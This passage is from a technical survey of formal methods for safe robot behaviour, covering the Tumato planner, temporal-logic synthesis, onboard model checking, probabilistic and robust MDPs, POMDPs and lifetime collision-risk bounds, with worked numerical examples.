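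The drawback is that Tumato accepts only models in which every state that is not unsafe belongs to the safe region. The factory model meets this condition, but models with speeds and distances usually don't. For example, a vehicle at 2 m/s with a person 1.5 metres ahead is not yet in an unsafe state but can no longer stop in time. The deletion procedure would drop this state and produce a policy that brakes earlier, whereas Tumato would report the state and stop without producing a policy.

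An engineer can get past such a report by adding an assumption that the state never occurs, so the planner no longer needs an entry for it. Some of these assumptions are harmless. The pick-and-place robot from the previous section has one variable for "there is an object on board" and another for "the object is secure", and 6 of its 24 combinations of values describe the object as secure when there is none on board. Those combinations don't need entries, as long as no action can lead to them.

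In the grid, 16 of the 25 cells have no permitted move under the one-step check, namely the four inner corners and 12 of the outer cells. Vermaelen and Holvoet note that the specification must exclude such cells by assumption, or there will be no policy. They call their policy "guaranteed safe" under these assumptions, but warn against calling it complete without them. However, the model's possible outcomes include drifting into an inner corner, which contradicts the assumption that the robot is never in one. The robot can reach an inner corner in two moves from the starting cell.

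The exclusion would be sound if the engineer also forbade the robot to enter the excluded state. In the vehicle example, the engineer would add a state rule against being at 2 m/s within 1.5 metres of a person, and keep the assumption that removes that state from the table. The planner may then report another state, slightly further back, and the engineer would repeat the process until the reports stop, which is the deletion procedure carried out by hand. On the grid without a "stay" action, this would correctly remove every cell. Even when safe states remain, the policy no longer has an entry for a robot that gets into an excluded state through a push or a sensor error.

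Vermaelen and Holvoet say they do not discuss how engineers should model these assumptions. The list of exclusions is probably the first thing to read when reviewing a Tumato policy.

### Fairness and the promise to reach the goal

Tumato's guarantee that the robot reaches its goals depends on fairness, which the proof by contradiction in the first section assumes. Because the model is finite, a robot that never arrives must visit some states infinitely often. In whichever of those states is closest to the goal, the intended effect must at some point stop occurring, or the robot would keep reaching a closer state, and this contradicts fairness.

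The argument holds only if every state has an action that leads closer to the goal. In the grid with "stay", the inner corners have no such action, so Tumato would not give the guarantee.

Fairness is a reasonable assumption for a workpiece that sometimes gets stuck, but it is wrong for a robot too weak to climb a slope, because every attempt fails for the same reason. It also fits badly when no outcome is the intended one, as in a coin toss. For this case, Vermaelen and Holvoet suggest two actions, one that intends heads with tails as the alternative and one that intends tails with heads as the alternative, so that the planner cannot count on either side. Safety is unaffected because it has to hold for both outcomes anyway.

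Vermaelen and Holvoet's 2025 translation of Tumato's specification language into linear temporal logic (LTL) makes it easier to see what exactly the planner promises. The logic has operators for "in the next state" ($X$), "in all states from now on" ($G$), "in some state from now on" ($F$) and "until" ($U$). For the pick-and-place robot, with the variables *obj*, *sec* and *c* from the previous section, typical formulas are:

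| Part of the specification | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| precondition | $G(\mathit{pickup} \rightarrow \mathit{at\_pickup})$ | it picks things up only at the pickup location |
| state rule | $G\,X((\mathit{obj} \land \neg\mathit{sec}) \rightarrow \neg c)$ | from the next state on, it is never in the corridor with a loose object |
| goal | $G(\mathit{obj} \rightarrow (\mathit{obj}\; U\, \neg\mathit{obj}))$ | whatever it loads, it eventually unloads |
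| policy entry | $G(s \rightarrow a)$ | in state $s$ it always carries out action $a$ |

The $X$ in the state rule exempts the first state, so a robot that starts in an unsafe state can still satisfy the formula.

Vermaelen and Holvoet describe the effects of an action $a$ with the formula $G(a \rightarrow (a\; U\,(e_1 \lor e_2 \lor \neg a)))$, which means that the action continues until one of its effects, $e_1$ or $e_2$, occurs or the robot abandons it. The simpler formula $G(a \rightarrow F(e_1 \lor e_2))$ would be too strong, because it would mean that one of the two effects follows every time the robot starts the action, even if the robot breaks it off halfway.

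Once the battery comes in, the goal gets weaker. With *bat* for a sufficient charge, the formula for unloading becomes

$$G((\mathit{obj} \land \mathit{bat}) \rightarrow ((\mathit{obj} \land \mathit{bat})\; U\,(\neg\mathit{obj} \lor \neg\mathit{bat}))).$$

A robot satisfies this if it unloads or if its battery runs low first. If the battery ran low on every trip, the robot could shuttle between the corridor and the charger forever without delivering anything, and every formula in the specification would still be true. Fairness does not rule this out, because no action has failed. The engineers have to prevent it by other means, such as a battery large enough for the trip and software that reports "ok" only when the charge is sufficient.

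LTL seems able to express more of Tumato's treatment of safety than Vermaelen and Holvoet claim. They say it cannot express all of it because it cannot compare different possible futures. But by the usual convention, an LTL formula is true of a system only if it is true of every possible run, so checking a model that contains all the alternative outcomes would reveal any unsafe one. They are right that LTL cannot describe how the planner chooses actions, which is by considering intended effects for progress and all effects for safety.

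The Tumato paper also describes verifying a finished policy against the formulas as unnecessary, since Tumato enforces the same conditions while it builds the policy. That is true if the planner and the solver contain no programming errors, but the paper formalises only the specification language, not the planner. For a robot that works among people, checking the finished policy is a sensible precaution, and it is far easier than computing the policy. A short separate program can go through each entry in the table, list its outcomes and test the state rules, which should take no more than a few seconds even for 2,688 states.

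### Comparison with hand-written programs

For a robot with 32 states, most engineers would write the behaviour by hand, typically as a diagram of modes and transitions, rather than use a planner. *An empirical evaluation of a formal approach versus ad hoc implementations* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2025) tests whether Tumato does better. Participants with different levels of experience in computer science programmed a robot's behaviour in whatever way they liked, and Vermaelen and Holvoet compared the results with Tumato implementations. They assessed usability, safety, whether the programs did the job, how well they coped with uncertain outcomes, and how easily they could be adapted, extended and scaled up. As far as Vermaelen and Holvoet know, this is the first study of a formal method for safe robot behaviour to involve participants.

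They conclude that hand-written programs give developers some flexibility but lack the rigorous safety guarantees of a formal method, and that the study supports Tumato's usefulness, particularly for managing complexity and making robust decisions.

No experiment was needed to show that hand-written programs without proofs lack guarantees. The findings on robustness and adaptability are more informative, because a careful programmer could in principle have matched the planner there. However, this is a single study of one planner, by researchers who developed it. It compares Tumato with improvised programs rather than other formal tools, so it is stronger evidence for using some formal method than for using Tumato in particular. A participant who forgets a hazard when writing a program by hand could also forget it when writing a Tumato specification.

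### Synthesis from temporal logic

Tumato's formulas came after the planner, but another line of research computes the robot's behaviour from formulas. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) describe the task and the robot's surroundings in LTL and generate a controller that is correct for every environment matching the description.

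In their running example, a robot searches a building with 12 regions for a character named Nemo, who can appear only in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. When the robot sees Nemo, it has to stay where it is and turn its camera on. If Nemo disappears, it turns the camera off and resumes the search. The specification has the form

$$\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_s,$$

where $\varphi_e$ describes what the environment may do (Nemo never appears in region 9, for instance) and $\varphi_s$ what the robot must do.

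The algorithm treats this as a game between the robot and its environment. In each round, the environment changes the sensor readings, and then the robot responds. If the robot can satisfy the formula against every permitted sequence of environment moves, the algorithm extracts a winning strategy. If not, it reports that the task is impossible. The deletion procedure solves the simplest game of this kind, in which the robot wins by never entering an unsafe state. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' games also include goals that the robot must reach repeatedly.

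A strategy for such goals needs memory. The next move of a robot in region 12 depends on where it has already looked, as well as on the region and the sensors. The strategy is therefore an *automaton*, a set of internal states with transitions between them, rather than a table indexed by the situation. Tumato does not need this memory because its state includes everything its goals depend on, such as the load and the battery.

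Tumato allows for the robot's own actions going wrong, whereas Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume perfect sensors and low-level controllers that always bring the robot to the next region, so the only uncertainty is in the environment. Tumato also attaches a fairness assumption to every action. The method of Kress-Gazit and colleagues has none built in, so engineers who want to rely on a blocked doorway becoming free again have to write this into $\varphi_e$, where a reviewer can see it and object.

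A robot can satisfy the formula $\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_s$ by preventing the environment from meeting the explicit assumption $\varphi_e$, because the formula is true whenever $\varphi_e$ is false. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention this possibility in passing. Suppose the engineers assume that people will always clear the doorway eventually. A robot that parks in the doorway makes the assumption false, and from then on the formula doesn't require it to deliver anything.

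The guarantee also ends if the environment breaks an assumption by itself. If Nemo appears in region 9, or somebody carries the robot to another room, the automaton most likely has no transition for the event, and execution halts. A complete Tumato policy would have an entry for the robot's new location. Halting is usually harmless for a slow ground robot, although people then have to rescue it.

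Like Tumato, the method finds contradictions between rules before the robot starts. In a larger example, a robot herds dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions under ten rules. In the first draft of the rules, one required the robot to start herding any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse. Another required it to start herding any dog it saw, and a third forbade it to herd a dog and a cat at once. When a dog and a cat appeared together, no behaviour could satisfy all three rules, so the algorithm produced no controller until the researchers amended the rule about cats.

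Vermaelen regards the amount of computation required as the main drawback of LTL methods. For unrestricted LTL, computation time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Kress-Gazit and colleagues avoid this by using a restricted class of formulas, for which the time grows with the cube of the number of states. They generated automata with 50,000 states in about an hour on an ordinary 2009 desktop computer. That is about 14 states per second, compared with 36 for Tumato's larger model on a machine more than a decade newer. These figures measure different things, and they do not show that Tumato is clearly faster. In both methods, each new yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states.

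### Model checking on board

Instead of using a precomputed policy, a robot can search for a safe plan whenever it meets an obstacle. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) showed that this search can be fast enough, contrary to the usual objection, even on a small robot with a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer.

*Model checking* is a technique that searches all possible runs of a model for one that violates a given property, and returns that run as a counterexample. Chandler and colleagues turn this around. They give the checker the property

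$$\neg(\mathit{safe}\; U\,(\mathit{safe} \land \mathit{horizon})),$$

which means that the robot has no safe way to reach a position with a clear path ahead. A counterexample is then a safe way out, and the robot carries it out as its plan.

The model has 15 states, which stand for positions around the robot after a turn or a stretch of straight driving. When the laser scanner detects an obstacle, the software uses the current scan to work out which of these positions are safe and which have a clear path beyond them. It tries the shortest plans first. A two-step plan turns left or right and drives on. If the robot is blocked on both sides, it turns twice and goes back the way it came. Otherwise it turns, drives a short way and turns again. An earlier project that used a standard model checker needed about 3 seconds per plan, although the checking itself took only about 20 milliseconds. The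 purpose-built version never took more than 22 milliseconds in total, and the robot's scanner delivers a new scan about every 200 milliseconds.

The experiments compared the model checker with a simple controller that reacts to one obstacle at a time. In 45 runs per method in a dead end, the simple controller collided three times and the model checker never did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the model checker's paths out of the dead end were significantly shorter. In two five-minute runs per method in a small playground, the simple controller collided six times and spent 89 seconds of one run and 79 of the other trapped in the dead end. The model checker had no collisions and needed 12 seconds in total to turn away from the entrance. The simple controller is a weak baseline, so these results show the value of looking several steps ahead more than that of planning on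 board.

Chandler and colleagues add two informal proofs. One shows that the robot can't get stuck in a corner by alternately turning left and right. The other shows that no obstacle enters a safety zone around the robot while it drives straight, provided that the obstacles stand still, the safety margin covers the error in the distance driven, and sideways error is negligible. This last condition is somewhat at odds with the pilot tests, in which the robot veered strongly to the right. The robot can still go round in circles, for example between parallel walls. It also has no destination, so the proofs have no counterpart to Tumato's guarantee about goals.

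Chandler and colleagues' method is similar to a precomputed policy. They fixed the 15 states, the possible manoeuvres and the order of preference in advance. The answers to seven yes-or-no questions about the scan, such as whether the path to the left is clear, determine which plans are available. There are at most 128 combinations of answers, so an engineer could compute the plans for all of them beforehand and store them in a table. The robot would behave the same way, except when choosing between equally good plans.

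Such a table would also show in advance which combinations have no plan. Currently, the robot discovers them only when it encounters them, and then it stops. Stopping and turning round to go back are both safe when the obstacles are stationary, and the planner assumes that turning back is safe without checking. In an aisle with people, however, someone may have walked up behind the robot, so turning back may be unsafe.

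## How is a policy chosen when outcomes have probabilities or sensing is incomplete?

The deletion procedure found no safe cell on the 5×5 grid for a robot that can only move and might drift, however rarely it drifts. If engineers know how often the robot drifts, they can instead look for the policy that gives it the best chance of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe state. A single equation defines that chance in a Markov decision process (MDP), where each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities.

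### The best chance of arriving safely

Let $p(s)$ be the greatest probability, over all policies, of reaching the goal from state $s$ without passing through an unsafe state. It is 1 at the goal and 0 in every unsafe state. In all other states,

$$p(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p(s').$$

The sum is the chance of success after action $a$, averaged over the states that $a$ may lead to. The policy takes the action with the largest sum.

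Suppose a vehicle has to cross a hall and can take either a crowded aisle or an outer corridor. On each attempt at the aisle, it gets through with probability 0.5, finds the way blocked and returns to the start with probability 0.496, and hits someone with probability 0.004. The corridor is never blocked, but it has a blind corner, and the vehicle hits someone there with probability 0.005. (These risks are far too high for a real vehicle, but they keep the arithmetic short.)

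The corridor is the better choice, with a 0.995 chance of success. A single attempt at the aisle is less risky, but the vehicle may need several attempts, and each one adds risk. If it always takes the aisle, its chance of success $x$ satisfies $x = 0.5 + 0.496x$, so $x = 0.5/0.504 \approx 0.992$. Trying the aisle once and then switching to the corridor gives about 0.994, which is still worse than taking the corridor from the start. A planner that lists possible outcomes without their probabilities would reject both routes, because either can end in a collision, and the vehicle would stay where it is.

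The calculation assumes that the outcome of each attempt at the aisle is independent of earlier attempts. If a parked trolley is blocking the aisle, the next attempt will fail too, and the vehicle will take the risk again with no chance of getting through. Engineers can correct this by adding a state variable that records whether the aisle was blocked on the last attempt.

The equation can also have more than one solution. If the vehicle may wait at the start, waiting leads back to the same state, so every value of $p$ from 0.995 to 1 solves the equation. A value of 1 would mean that a vehicle could wait forever and still be certain to arrive. The true probability is always the smallest solution, here 0.995.

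### What PRISM and Storm compute

PRISM and Storm are *probabilistic model checkers*, programs that build an MDP from a description and compute probabilities for it. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, write the problem above as the query

$$P_{\max=?}\,[\neg \mathit{hazard}\; U\; \mathit{goal}],$$

which asks for the maximum probability of avoiding the hazard until the robot reaches the goal. PRISM returns the number and a policy that achieves it. For this type of query, the best policy needs no memory and no randomness, so it is a table with one action per state. More complicated tasks may require memory, as in the search for Nemo.

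A model checker can also verify a property for all policies at once. The formula $P_{\geq 0.8}[F^{\leq 10}\,\mathit{goal}]$ is true only if the robot reaches its goal within 10 steps with a probability of at least 0.8, whatever choices it makes. If the policy is already fixed, the model checker computes how likely each event is under that policy. Engineers can use this to check a policy table produced by another planner or written by hand.

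An engineer can't judge safety from the maximum probability alone. A result of 0.995 may mean that the robot hits someone on 0.5% of its trips, or that it gets stuck on 0.5% of them and never hits anyone. A separate query for the probability of ever reaching the hazard distinguishes these cases. Minimising only that probability usually produces a robot that stays at its charger, so engineers have to weigh several objectives. PRISM supports this for MDPs, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues show a mobile robot's trade-off curve between avoiding collisions, reaching the target and saving energy.

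Most of these tools use *value iteration*, which starts with 0 everywhere except at the goal and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. For a vehicle that only uses the aisle, the value at the start becomes 0.5, then 0.748, then 0.871, and approaches 0.992. If the program stops too early, its answer is wrong. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) therefore describes certificates that bound the true value from both sides. An upper bound is easy to check. For the vehicle that can choose either route, putting 0.996 into the right-hand side of the equation gives 0.995. Since the result is no larger than the input, the true probability cannot exceed 0.996.

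Robots already use such policies outside the laboratory. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes mobile robots in offices and care homes whose software repeatedly solves MDPs as the map changes, which is closer to replanning than to a fixed table. It also describes underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks. In a real-world trial, the computed policies performed better than existing hand-designed ones.

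### A safety controller for a welding cell

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) covers every step from listing hazards to computing a policy. Its example is a manufacturing cell at a British company, where an operator works alongside a robot arm and a spot welder. The arm is fixed in place, but the method would also work for a vehicle. In the existing cell, a range finder and a light barrier trigger an emergency stop when someone comes too close. Gleirscher and Calinescu wanted a controller that could respond more mildly, such as by slowing the arm, and restart the work afterwards.

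For each hazard, the engineer writes down when it is present, which sensor detects it, how the controller may respond and when work may resume. For instance, if the operator is close to the active welder, the controller can stop the arm and the welder and tell the operator to leave. The tool YAP turns these descriptions into an MDP, and PRISM then computes a policy that chooses among the responses.

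Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven models, each adding one hazard or accident to the previous one. They measured *accident freedom*, the probability that no accident happens between the controller sensing a hazard and the return to a safe state. The table gives the lowest value over all hazard states, for policies that maximise productivity and for policies that optimise only the safety controller's own actions.

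| Event added | States in the model | Lowest accident freedom, productivity | Lowest accident freedom, safety controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| operator close to the active welder | 322 | 1 | 1 |
| operator inside the guarded area | 930 | 0 | 0.95 |
| injury from welding sparks | 1,088 | 0 | 1 |
| operator and arm at the workbench together | 7,675 | 1 | 1 |
| operator at the workbench while the arm is away | 21,281 | 0 | 1 |
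| arm touches the operator | 21,965 | 1 | 1 |
| arm hits the operator hard | 21,670 | 0 | 1 |

PRISM needed less than a minute for each policy. In four of the seven models, maximising productivity produced a policy with at least one hazard state from which an accident was certain.

The column of ones is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because accident freedom counts only hazards that the controller has sensed. The model gives the range finder a 5% chance of missing the operator, but these misses do not lower accident freedom. The MDP also leaves open some decisions of the operator, the arm and the welder, and PRISM chooses those too when it optimises the policy. A policy can therefore look safe partly because PRISM chose favourable moves for the operator. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge this and propose treating the problem as a game in future work.

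They had no data from the factory either and "had to make best guesses of probabilities". Besides the 5% for the range finder, they assumed a 10% chance that the operator enters the cell while the machines are active, and a 20% chance of an accident if the controller misses the operator near the welder or responds too late.

They had not yet run the controller in the real cell. A follow-up, *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021), generates code from the controller and derives a set of tests that can show the code is correct, under certain assumptions about the implementation. This covers the step from policy to software, but the probabilities in the model are still guesses.

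### When the probabilities are uncertain

A *robust MDP* replaces each exact probability with a range or some other set of possible values, and the policy has to do as well as possible in the worst case. The equation gains a minimum:

$$p(s) = \max_a \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} P(s')\, p(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that the engineers consider possible for action $a$ in state $s$.

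This can change the decision. Suppose the engineers have watched the aisle for months and know that the risk of a collision there is between 0.003 and 0.005 per attempt. They have little data on the corridor, so its risk could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.012. In the worst case, the aisle gives $0.5/0.505 \approx 0.990$ and the corridor 0.988, so the robust policy takes the aisle. With the single estimates of 0.004 and 0.005, the corridor was better. If the engineers collected more data on the corridor, the choice might change back to it.

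Badings and colleagues explain that such policies are quick to compute, in time polynomial in the size of the model, if the sets are convex and the worst case may be chosen separately for every state and action. The second condition, called *rectangularity*, is often unrealistic. A wet floor makes every turn slippery, but a rectangular model also allows for a floor that is slippery only where slipping does the most damage. The policy may then be too cautious because it protects against a floor that can't exist. Without such conditions, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

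*Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis "overly pessimistic" because it treats the environment as an opponent. Several policies may have the same worst-case performance but perform differently when conditions are better. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents a method for selecting one that also does well in those conditions. The method adds little computing time and does not reduce worst-case performance, but it cannot help when the worst case itself is unrealistic.

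### One table for many buildings

A manufacturer usually doesn't know which building a robot will work in. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that brings coffee to a desk across a slippery floor. A chair stands somewhere in the room, and each possible position gives a different MDP. The manufacturer wants the robot to succeed with at least 99% probability in as many rooms as possible.

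The robot scans the room when it enters, so it can use a different policy for each position of the chair. It chooses the policy by following a tree of yes-or-no questions about the position, with a policy at the end of each branch. If the chair is in the upper left, the robot goes through the bottom right corner, and if the chair is on the right, the robot follows the left wall. If the chair is near the entrance, no policy reaches 99%, and developers can see this in the tree before they ship the robot.

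Solving every MDP separately takes too long when there are millions of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead set up a game in which one player chooses the robot's actions and an opponent chooses, at every step, which MDP applies. The opponent can therefore move the chair while the robot is driving. If the robot can still reach 99%, the same policy works for every position of the chair. If it can't, the only reason may be that the opponent is unrealistically strong, so the algorithm splits the set of rooms in two and tries again on each half.

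In one benchmark, the algorithm took less than 30 minutes to find 246 policies that together cover 94 million MDPs. Solving the MDPs one by one covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours. This is promising for precomputed policies because the manufacturer can do the work once, and the robot only has to find its branch of the tree. The robot must still measure the chair's position correctly, and the chair must stay there.

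### When the sensors do not reveal the state

If the robot can't tell which state it is in, a table indexed by states is no use. The usual approach is to keep a *belief*, which gives each state a probability based on everything the robot has done and observed so far. An MDP with incomplete sensing is called a *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

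$$b'(s') = \alpha \, Z(o \mid s',a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s),$$

where $Z(o \mid s',a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s'$, and $\alpha$ scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the factory vehicle has just told its belt to stop, and there is a 2% chance that the belt is still running. A sensor recognises a running belt 90% of the time and a stopped belt 95% of the time. If it reports that the belt has stopped, the probability of a running belt falls to

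$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.10}{0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.98 \times 0.95} \approx 0.2\%.$$

If it reports a running belt, the probability rises to about 27%. The belt has probably stopped even then, but the vehicle should send the stop command again before it drives into the corridor.

A POMDP policy assigns an action to every belief. Even with two states there are infinitely many beliefs, since the probability that the belt is running can be any number from 0 to 1. Considering only the beliefs the robot can reach helps for short tasks, but their number multiplies with every action and observation. If the number of steps is unlimited, deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. For an MDP, an algorithm can answer the same question in polynomial time.

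A policy that must avoid unsafe states with certainty is somewhat easier to find, because it depends only on which states are possible, not how likely each one is. A finite model has finitely many sets of possible states, although the factory vehicle's 32 states already form more than four billion.

*Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) makes the policy synthesis problem decidable by fixing a maximum number of steps. For every possible sequence of observations, the policy must reach a belief in which the goal is sufficiently likely, and must keep the probability of an unsafe state below a limit in every belief on the way.

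Their method uses a constraint solver to find a single plan that works if the sensors give particular readings. At each step, it then looks for a safe continuation for every other possible reading. If a reading has none, the method rules out plans that begin with the same steps and uses the solver to find another.

In the test problem, a robot crosses a kitchen of 24 cells with obstacles in unknown places and picks up a cup within 20 steps. The problem has roughly $10^{21}$ possible plans, and the method checked only about 120 of them in the largest test. The computing time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

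Wang and colleagues illustrate their definition of safety with the last step, picking up the cup. The left hand has a 90% chance of success and the right hand 85%, and each has a 10% risk of hitting the storage area. A planner that maximises expected reward chooses the left hand. But if the sensor then reports no cup, the probability that the left hand has caused a collision rises to 28%, above the 20% limit. With the right hand, the belief stays within the limits whatever the sensor reports, so their method chooses the right hand.

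This is an odd reason to prefer the right hand, because both hands carry the same risk of a collision. The rule limits the probability the robot may assign, after the event, to a collision having happened, so good sensors make the rule harder to satisfy. With a perfect collision sensor, neither hand would pass, since one possible reading would put that probability at 100%. A blind robot could use either hand, because the probability would be 10%. The limit also applies to each belief separately, so small risks can add up over the 20 steps if the robot can carry on after a collision.

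**Safe choices first, reward second.** In *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2021), from universities in Austin, Nijmegen and Delft, split the problem in two. They first use only the variables that matter for safety and compute every action that keeps the robot safe against any behaviour of an opponent. Then they choose the most rewarding policy from the actions that remain. (A component that enforced these permitted actions during operation would be a shield.)

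The split requires that the robot perfectly observe everything relevant to safety and that the opponent have no influence on the reward. Carr and colleagues admit that these assumptions are strong, and defend them with three examples.

A delivery drone doesn't know its exact position in a city, but it can see where it is relative to a balloon that guides it. It must stay within range of the balloon without touching it. On a 15×15 grid, the safety part of the problem has 24 states and took 0.23 seconds to solve, while the delivery part has 37,065 states and took about 14 minutes. A combined model in which the balloon moves at random has 503,930 states, took almost two hours, and gives no safety guarantee.

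The second example is a car in a driving simulator. It can't see most of the traffic lights ahead, but its sensors measure exactly where a pedestrian is. One safety rule forbids it to drive fast next to the pedestrian. The safe policy often prevents the car from going straight through an intersection, so the car has to take routes where it has less information about the lights.

For the physical test, a small wheeled robot collected samples in a model of a Mars mission. Its battery lasts five moves, and an opponent can switch between two charging stations every five moves. One sample is three moves from one of the stations, so a round trip would take six. The safe policy therefore forbids the last move towards that sample, and the reward planner doesn't send the robot in that direction at all. The whole computation took 1.4 seconds. The robot ran the precomputed policy, but Carr and colleagues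 simulated its readings of the samples. The test shows that the policy works on a real machine, but provides little evidence about whether a robot's sensors can meet the assumption of perfect observation.

A robot that doesn't know which of several models describes its surroundings faces much the same problem as one with poor sensors, because the correct model is another hidden variable. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) extends the work on families of MDPs to robots that can observe neither the full state nor which member of the family they are in. Its method gives the robot a single policy with limited memory and improves that policy for the member of the family on which it performs worst.

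Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, consider several experts who disagree about the model. They compute a single policy with the best worst-case performance across the experts' models, and test their algorithms on extended versions of standard benchmark problems. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) studies the same models with a limited number of steps. The environment stays fixed throughout a run, so the robot can rule out models that do not fit its observations. An opponent therefore cannot dry a wet floor partway through a run, but computing the policy still involves the difficulties of solving POMDPs.

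### Risk per trip and risk over a lifetime

All these probabilities refer to a single run. If a vehicle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision on each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one collision in 15,000 trips is

$$1 - 0.9999^{15000} \approx 0.78.$$

A vehicle that makes 20 trips a day reaches that number in about two years, and a fleet of 50 reaches it in 15 days. To keep the total risk at 1%, the risk per trip would have to be about 1 in 1.5 million. If the trips are not independent, for instance because a worn brake affects many of them, the chance of at least one collision may be lower, but a vehicle that has one collision is more likely to have another.

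In *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017) give a bound that covers the robot's whole lifetime. Their robot knows its own position but has only noisy measurements of the obstacles around it. They draw a region around each obstacle, called an *ε-shadow*, that contains the whole obstacle with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. If the space that the robot will ever pass through touches none of the shadows, then

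$$P(\text{any collision}) \leq \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n,$$

because a collision with an obstacle is possible only if part of it lies outside its shadow.

The bound doesn't depend on how far or how often the robot drives, because the uncertainty is about where fixed obstacles are. If there is no pillar on the route today, there will be none on the 15,000th trip. The argument fails if an obstacle moves, so it suits walls and racks much better than people.

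A robot that avoids only the points that are individually likely to be occupied can still take a route with a high chance of collision. Suppose a post stands in one of 100 places, all equally likely. Each place has only a 1% chance of containing the post, but a route through 50 of them has a 50% chance of hitting it. A shadow prevents this mistake because it must contain the entire obstacle with high probability.

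To find a good bound, the algorithm enlarges each shadow until it almost touches the route. Distant obstacles can then have very large shadows, so they add almost nothing to the total risk. In one test, the algorithm certified that a route's collision risk was at most 0.0022%, using six collision checks per obstacle. Estimating such a small risk by simulation would take very many runs. Sometimes the measurements are so poor that no route qualifies.

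When a robot takes new measurements during a trip, limiting its average risk to $\varepsilon$ doesn't ensure that every route it chooses is safe enough. Axelrod and colleagues show two ways this can happen. In the first, the robot tosses a coin and takes a route with risk $1.5\varepsilon$ on heads and $0.5\varepsilon$ on tails. The average risk is exactly $\varepsilon$, but half the time the robot takes a route already known to exceed the limit. In the second, random sensor noise determines the route instead of a coin. Axelrod and colleagues therefore require the risk to stay within the limit for every possible sequence of observations.

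The other cheat uses replanning. Say the limit is 0.3, and the robot chooses a route past three obstacles with risks of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. After it has passed the first obstacle safely, it switches to a shorter route on which the remaining risks are 0.2 and 0.1. At every moment, the route ahead has a risk of no more than 0.3. But the total risk is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.44$. (The preprint gives 0.51, which would be right if the robot took a risk of 0.3 twice. Axelrod and colleagues changed this to more than 0.65 in the journal version, which does not match the numbers in their own figure.)

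They treat the limit as a budget. At every moment, the risk the robot has already taken plus the expected risk of the rest of its route must not exceed $\varepsilon$. In the example, the first obstacle uses 0.2 of the 0.3, and the robot doesn't get it back by surviving. This leaves 0.1, so the original route, which adds 0.1, is still allowed, but the shorter one, which adds 0.3, is not.

A policy computed in full for one trip can't exceed its risk limit through replanning, because the calculation already includes all its later decisions. The limit applies to each trip separately, however, so engineers still have to account for the whole fleet and its working life when they set it.

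### Are estimated probabilities better than none?

Vermaelen and Holvoet avoid probabilities because some failures are too sporadic for their probability to be estimated, and serious accidents are rarer still. To show with 95% confidence that the risk per trip is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 trips without an accident. To show that it is below 1 in 1.5 million, they would need about 4.5 million such trips. If they change the software or the building in the meantime, the earlier trips may no longer count.

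But a list of outcomes also involves a judgement about probability. An engineer who leaves brake failure off the list treats its probability as zero, while adding it gives it the same weight as a blocked doorway. As Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out in their 2025 review, many technical standards also use safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, and a list of outcomes cannot show that a machine meets these levels.

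Badings and colleagues argue that precise probabilities are not enough and favour a middle way, such as robust MDPs. These better reflect the uncertainty left by missing data, but engineers still have to choose the sets of possible probabilities. If the true probability lies outside its set, the guarantee fails, just as it does when an outcome is missing from a list. If the sets are very wide, the robust policy may be too cautious to do anything useful.

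A list of possible outcomes is easiest to justify when the robot has an action that avoids the hazard under every outcome the engineers can reasonably expect, as with the running belt. Estimating how often a workpiece gets stuck doesn't help in that case. When every useful action carries some risk, a list can't distinguish a good route from a bad one, and even a rough estimate of the probabilities helps.

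The estimate often doesn't need to be very accurate to support a decision. In the two-route example, given the figures for the aisle, the corridor is better if its collision risk is below about 0.8%. An engineer who is confident that the risk is well below that can choose the corridor without knowing whether the risk is 0.3% or 0.5%. *Parametric model checking*, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe as a form of sensitivity analysis, does this for larger models by leaving unknown probabilities as variables and calculating how the result depends on them. Deciding whether either route is safe enough is much harder, and the engineer still needs a number backed by evidence for that.

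## How is the guarantee extended to continuous motion?

The tables and MDPs so far move a robot from one listed state to the next. A real vehicle also has a speed, and it keeps rolling after its controller has decided to stop. Suppose it drives at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and then brakes at 1 m/s². Before it stands still, it covers

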